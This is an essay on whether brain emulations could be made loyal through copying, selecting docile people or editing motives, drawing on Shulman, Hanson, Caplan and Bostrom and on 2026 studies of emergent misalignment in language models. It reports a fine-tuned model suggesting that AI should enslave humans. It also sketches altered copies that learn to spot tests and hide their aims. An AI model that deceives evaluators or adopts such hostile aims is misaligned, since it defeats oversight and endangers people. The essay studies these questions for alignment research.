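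A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one loyal person, perhaps one copy for each other resident. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution, or to create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Rival governments could also use loyal copies to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, restrict them to short public messages, and regularly return them to a saved state so that they couldn't take military secrets home.

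He therefore thinks loyal copies would make it easier to establish a single world government. This raises the risk of a terrible government, but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition will gradually eliminate everything people value. He advises selecting, testing and educating the earliest emulations very carefully.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that very large loyal groups may be harder to build than Shulman suggests. He observes that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. For example, values agree more within one brain than within a family, and more within a firm than within a nation.

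He suspects that Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that can be installed in every part of a large organisation with almost no effort. But values may not be separable from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, for example because they know different things. It also matters which values they share, since copies who all put themselves first would still compete, as one reader of the post points out. Hanson adds that evolution and culture have long been making people loyal to their teams, so making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

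Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains with less effort. A farmer who wasted his land risked starving or losing out to a better farmer, whether or not the two shared any values. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other people's copies, and applying the same rights within a group would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained worker could coordinate somewhat more easily, but he sees no reason to expect this to produce loyal groups the size of a civilisation.

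Shulman's method doesn't require anyone to separate values from skills, because a fresh copy has the same motives as the last one, wherever in the brain they are. The difficulty begins when the emulation has to learn. An owner who keeps one lawyer running permanently so that she can learn, and copies her each morning, has to check each evening whether she has changed. Suppose this takes 3,000 staged tests of an hour each. If 10,000 copies each work 12 hours a day, the tests add 2.5 per cent to the total running time. If the owner instead has 1,000 different specialists with ten copies each, testing every specialist takes 25 times as much running time as the work. So Hanson's point about how much work it takes to detect change seems right for an economy of many specialists, but not for one that runs on a few.

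Hanson's alternative, contracts, is also weak when copies are short-lived. Contracts work largely because people who break them lose future income. A copy who will end this evening has no future income, though a copy who will retire instead has more to lose. The owner could fine the lawyer's other copies, but this deters the short-lived copy only if she cares about them. Contracts with such copies therefore seem to need at least a little of the shared loyalty Shulman describes.

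### Whether owners would choose docile minds

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, thinks the choice of whom to scan would settle most of the matter. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, he asks why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who serve an employer without complaint. Emulations selected in this way would pose no serious threat to humans. A month later, Caplan set out the argument in five steps:

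1. Most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. If the law allows slavery, owners will consider it.
3. An owner's only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is that the owner doesn't know what the worker can do, especially if the owner can choose docile people.
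4. Copying removes that ignorance. The owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all later copies with pain if they achieve less.
5. Because the emulations are docile, they are unlikely to rebel, and so human control lasts.

Caplan doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a good outcome. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them.

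Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks emulations are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work out of them by torture. He develops this argument in *The Future of Slavery*, a review of research on slavery. There he distinguishes full control, in which the owner directs everything and often uses pain, from arrangements that let slaves manage their own work and keep some of the income. Owners used the second kind for complex jobs that need attention and initiative, as most emulations' jobs would.

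Hanson could find no data on docility among slaves. Psychologists treat docility as part of a trait called passivity, which is mostly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. The economic historian Bradley Hansen objects in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong, so its historical claims should be read with some caution.

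Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because the first scans would destroy the brain, either the first people scanned regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will.

The disagreement matters a great deal for Hanson's wider forecasts. Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged it about 80 per cent wrong, largely because he expected emulations to care only about pleasing their owners. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted 63 per cent wrong from the same answers, or 31 per cent if the disagreements about docility are excluded. Both expect competition to favour the people, training and working habits that produce the most, so they differ mainly over whether docile people are productive.

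Hanson's evidence on this is about averages, but an owner could look for an exceptional person. Suppose one lawyer in 1,000 is brilliant, one in 100 is unusually docile, and the two traits are unrelated. Then one in 100,000 is both, which makes 50 candidates among five million lawyers. Even a moderate tendency for docile people to be less productive would leave a few. An owner would have to persuade one of them to be scanned, but docile people may be easy to persuade.

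A docile lawyer still might not be safe, because a thief who stole her saved state could give her orders as easily as the owner could. She would also need somebody to tell her what to do. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey notes that if a human owner checks on the workers once a day, they experience three or four years between checks, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. He expects a company with so much human control to lose to one whose managers could use their own judgement.

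### Bostrom's drugs for motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more direct method in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers could give copies of an emulation software versions of drugs and see what happens to their goals. An emulation already has human motives, and researchers could adjust them this way without understanding its design.

An owner could search for a more loyal worker in the same way as for a faster one, by making blind changes to copies and keeping those that test well. But loyalty is much harder to score than speed. Suppose that, out of 10,000 altered copies, 200 become more loyal and 100 become better at recognising a test and hiding what they want. If only these 300 pass, a third of the copies the owner keeps are deceivers, and further tests of the same kind won't remove them.

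Drugs are also a crude tool for this purpose. A drug that reduces fear or increases trust might make the lawyer less likely to betray clients out of anxiety, but it wouldn't help her decide what to do when two clients' interests conflict. If the owner has already chosen a decent person, a small adjustment may be enough, and large changes would risk damaging the motives that made her a good choice.

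Bostrom also worried that moral objections might slow down experiments on motives more than experiments on ability. Emulations could then become extremely capable before anyone had learned to test or adjust their goals. Less scrupulous teams might also take the lead.

### What insecure code did to a language model

Nobody can yet test whether an emulation's values can be separated from its skills, but language models have unexpectedly provided relevant evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one thing badly also changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

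Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, summarises the main experiment. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. For instance, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

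The rate depends heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the 20 per cent comes from eight questions the team selected. On a broader set of 48 questions that the team fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Two controls help explain the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the team trained models on secure code, so training on programming was not enough to cause it. It also did not arise when the training material presented the same kind of insecure code as educational, for example for a course on security. This material was nearly the same as the text that caused the effect, but it implied different intentions on the part of whoever wrote the code.

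Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison with secure code on four models. They asked each version the eight questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
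| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code did the most harm in every case, though even secure code made the two Qwen models somewhat worse.

The educational control is less reliable in small models. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both sets of insecure code. The ordinary set led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, and the educational set in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the reverse of the original finding.

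### Explanations from 2026

Most current explanations involve personas. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. A malicious or careless character would write flawed code without any excuse, so training on such code may shift the model towards that character, who would also give bad advice about money and admire dictators.

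Nadaf's evidence for this is the most direct. He had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. He repeated this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions, out of 5,120, for each. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

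Nadaf then removed all activity along these directions while the model was being trained on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. When he instead added activity along the same directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. So the model already contained something that could produce the behaviour, and the training used it. However, he studied only one model.

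Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such characters. In four models, harmful training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features could make well-behaved models misaligned up to 62 per cent of the time, and suppressing them could bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. A search through a million web documents linked these features to stories about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers that a model had written from the stories reliably caused misalignment, but training on the stories themselves did not.

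Costa and Vicente think the model also becomes less able to play distinct characters. They had models answer 30 questions about morality in the role of 100 different people, ten times each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. After training on secure code, it did so 48 per cent of the time, so part of the change seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

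A rival explanation, which does not involve personas, is that training adjusts many weights to improve the code and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour, so the wider damage is a by-product. Nadaf tested this by measuring the first training step. In 69 per cent of his groups of test questions, the insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the identical code with an educational purpose did. This favours the persona explanation, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push common to both versions.

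How far a lesson spreads also depends on the role the model plays while learning it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model to cheat for high scores while it played a character such as a playful mentor. The cheating stayed partly confined to that role, but the measure of confinement fell from 18.5 points to about zero when they first taught the model to respond in the role much as it normally does. This suggests that if the lawyer has to practise ruthless negotiation, she should do it clearly as a performance and not as part of her usual manner.

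These results partly support both Shulman and Hanson. A few directions strongly influenced the model's conduct on every subject, which is surprisingly close to the small file of values that Hanson thought Shulman had in mind. But a change in one skill altered that conduct, as Hanson feared. Nadaf also could not separate the skill from the wider conduct, because the treatment that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the subject of its training. He measured both with the same kind of score, though, so this result may partly reflect his method.

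The lawyer would probably be less fragile. A programmer whose employer asks for flawed code doesn't usually start recommending crimes, because she knows who she is and why she is writing it. Still, an owner who had trained the lawyer in aggressive tax avoidance would be wise to question her on other subjects. If that training had made 6 per cent of her answers alarming, 50 questions would give the owner a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

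### How far anyone can read a mind

Hanson expects emulations to be capable of surface mind-reading of one another, and the owner might use this to let the lawyer's trusted earlier self examine her later self. The earlier copy would notice thoughts she found strange, so nobody would have to decode anything. This should work best soon after the two have separated, while their brains still correspond closely. But it would reveal only what the later copy was thinking at that moment, so a willingness to take bribes might not show until somebody offered her one.

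Readers of language models have the opposite advantage. Vetter's team and Nadaf could find hidden tendencies because they could compare thousands of runs, though they still had to decide in advance which trait or behaviour to look for. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined the "verbalisable" representations of language models, those that a model can put into words. For the lawyer, these would presumably be the motives the owner could ask her about. Motives she doesn't know she has or doesn't want to admit are harder to deal with.

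An owner might be able to predict how a course of study will affect her. In Nadaf's model, measurements taken before any training correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far its preference for misaligned answers later shifted on different questions. However, most of this correlation reflected how easily any training could change the answers to a given question, so an owner couldn't use the measurements to identify dangerous courses. The measurements also required gradients, which may not be available for an emulation.

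### What editing would add

Without editing, an owner who discovers that the lawyer has become dishonest can only restore her to an earlier saved state, try to persuade her, or change her incentives. Going back five years erases everything she has learned since. An edit that removed the dishonesty and kept her knowledge of tax law would be very valuable, particularly for a worker with rare experience.

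Researchers don't yet have a dependable way to remove misalignment from a language model. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights of models that had already become misaligned, and none removed the tendency. After one of them, he could bring the behaviour back by adding no more activity along the old directions than he had needed before, and about 97 per cent of the structure he had tried to remove was back in the same place. Blocking the directions while a trained model was answering removed only about a third of the misalignment. His results suggest that prevention works better than repair, though he didn't try every kind of edit. Vetter's team did better by suppressing single features, but this works only while the suppression continues.

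Anyone who could repair a mind's loyalty by editing it could also impose loyalty on it. The government in Shulman's scenario has to find at least one capable person who already supports it, and a very unpleasant government might have trouble finding enough such people. With reliable editing, it could make any skilled person loyal. Contracts would offer her little protection, because they depend on her being able to refuse, and an edit could remove her wish to refuse. A thief could also steal a saved state of her mind and edit it to change whom she works for.

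Imposed values could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, points out that stored minds could preserve values far better than writing does, since people could ask them what they thought of each new decision. Such a mind might guard democracy, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion. Copying alone would make this possible, but editing would also let whoever was in power decide the mind's opinions before it was stored.

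### Harm and consent

Even control without editing could harm the copies, since a staged threat frightens the copy who faces it and a staged temptation deceives her. Trials of altered minds are much worse. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 settings on 1,570 altered copies each, and nine settings in ten make the lawyer ill, as Shulman's expectation of mostly harmful results might suggest. About 1.4 million copies would spend a day cognitively impaired or mentally ill. The owner could prevent nearly all of this by trying each setting on ten copies first, since severe harm would be obvious even in ten, but about 9,000 copies would still be ill for a day.

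Caplan would count none of this as suffering. Anders Sandberg is more cautious in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014). He proposes that people assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. For an emulated mouse, that means at least the care a laboratory owes a living mouse. He also suggests developing software painkillers, which could block pain more completely than real drugs do. These would help in many experiments, but not in those that study distress or motivation.

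Sandberg also stresses how vulnerable an emulation is. Anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy her without her knowledge. Unlike an ordinary research subject, who can walk out of the laboratory, she can leave only if somebody has made that possible.

The lawyer could consent before the owner makes the copies, and each copy would remember consenting. But she may have agreed while thinking of the copies as other people. The copy who wakes up in the trial has a much stronger interest in the decision, and a severely impaired copy may no longer be able to withdraw. A fair agreement might let an independent observer stop the trial, and give each injured copy a choice between treatment, retirement, and a pause until a cure exists. Restoring an injured copy to her saved state would not cure her in the sense that treatment would, unless she believes that she survives in the restored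 copy.

Consent also restrains owners much less when people can be copied. A medical researcher who needs 3,000 volunteers must offer terms that 3,000 people will accept, while the owner of an emulation needs only one person to agree. In his review, Hanson makes the same point about slavery, conceding that if it were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. Among billions of people, somebody would probably agree to almost any experiment, perhaps because she doesn't care what happens to her copies. Rules that protect the copies would therefore have to limit what owners may do to them, whatever the original person agreed to.
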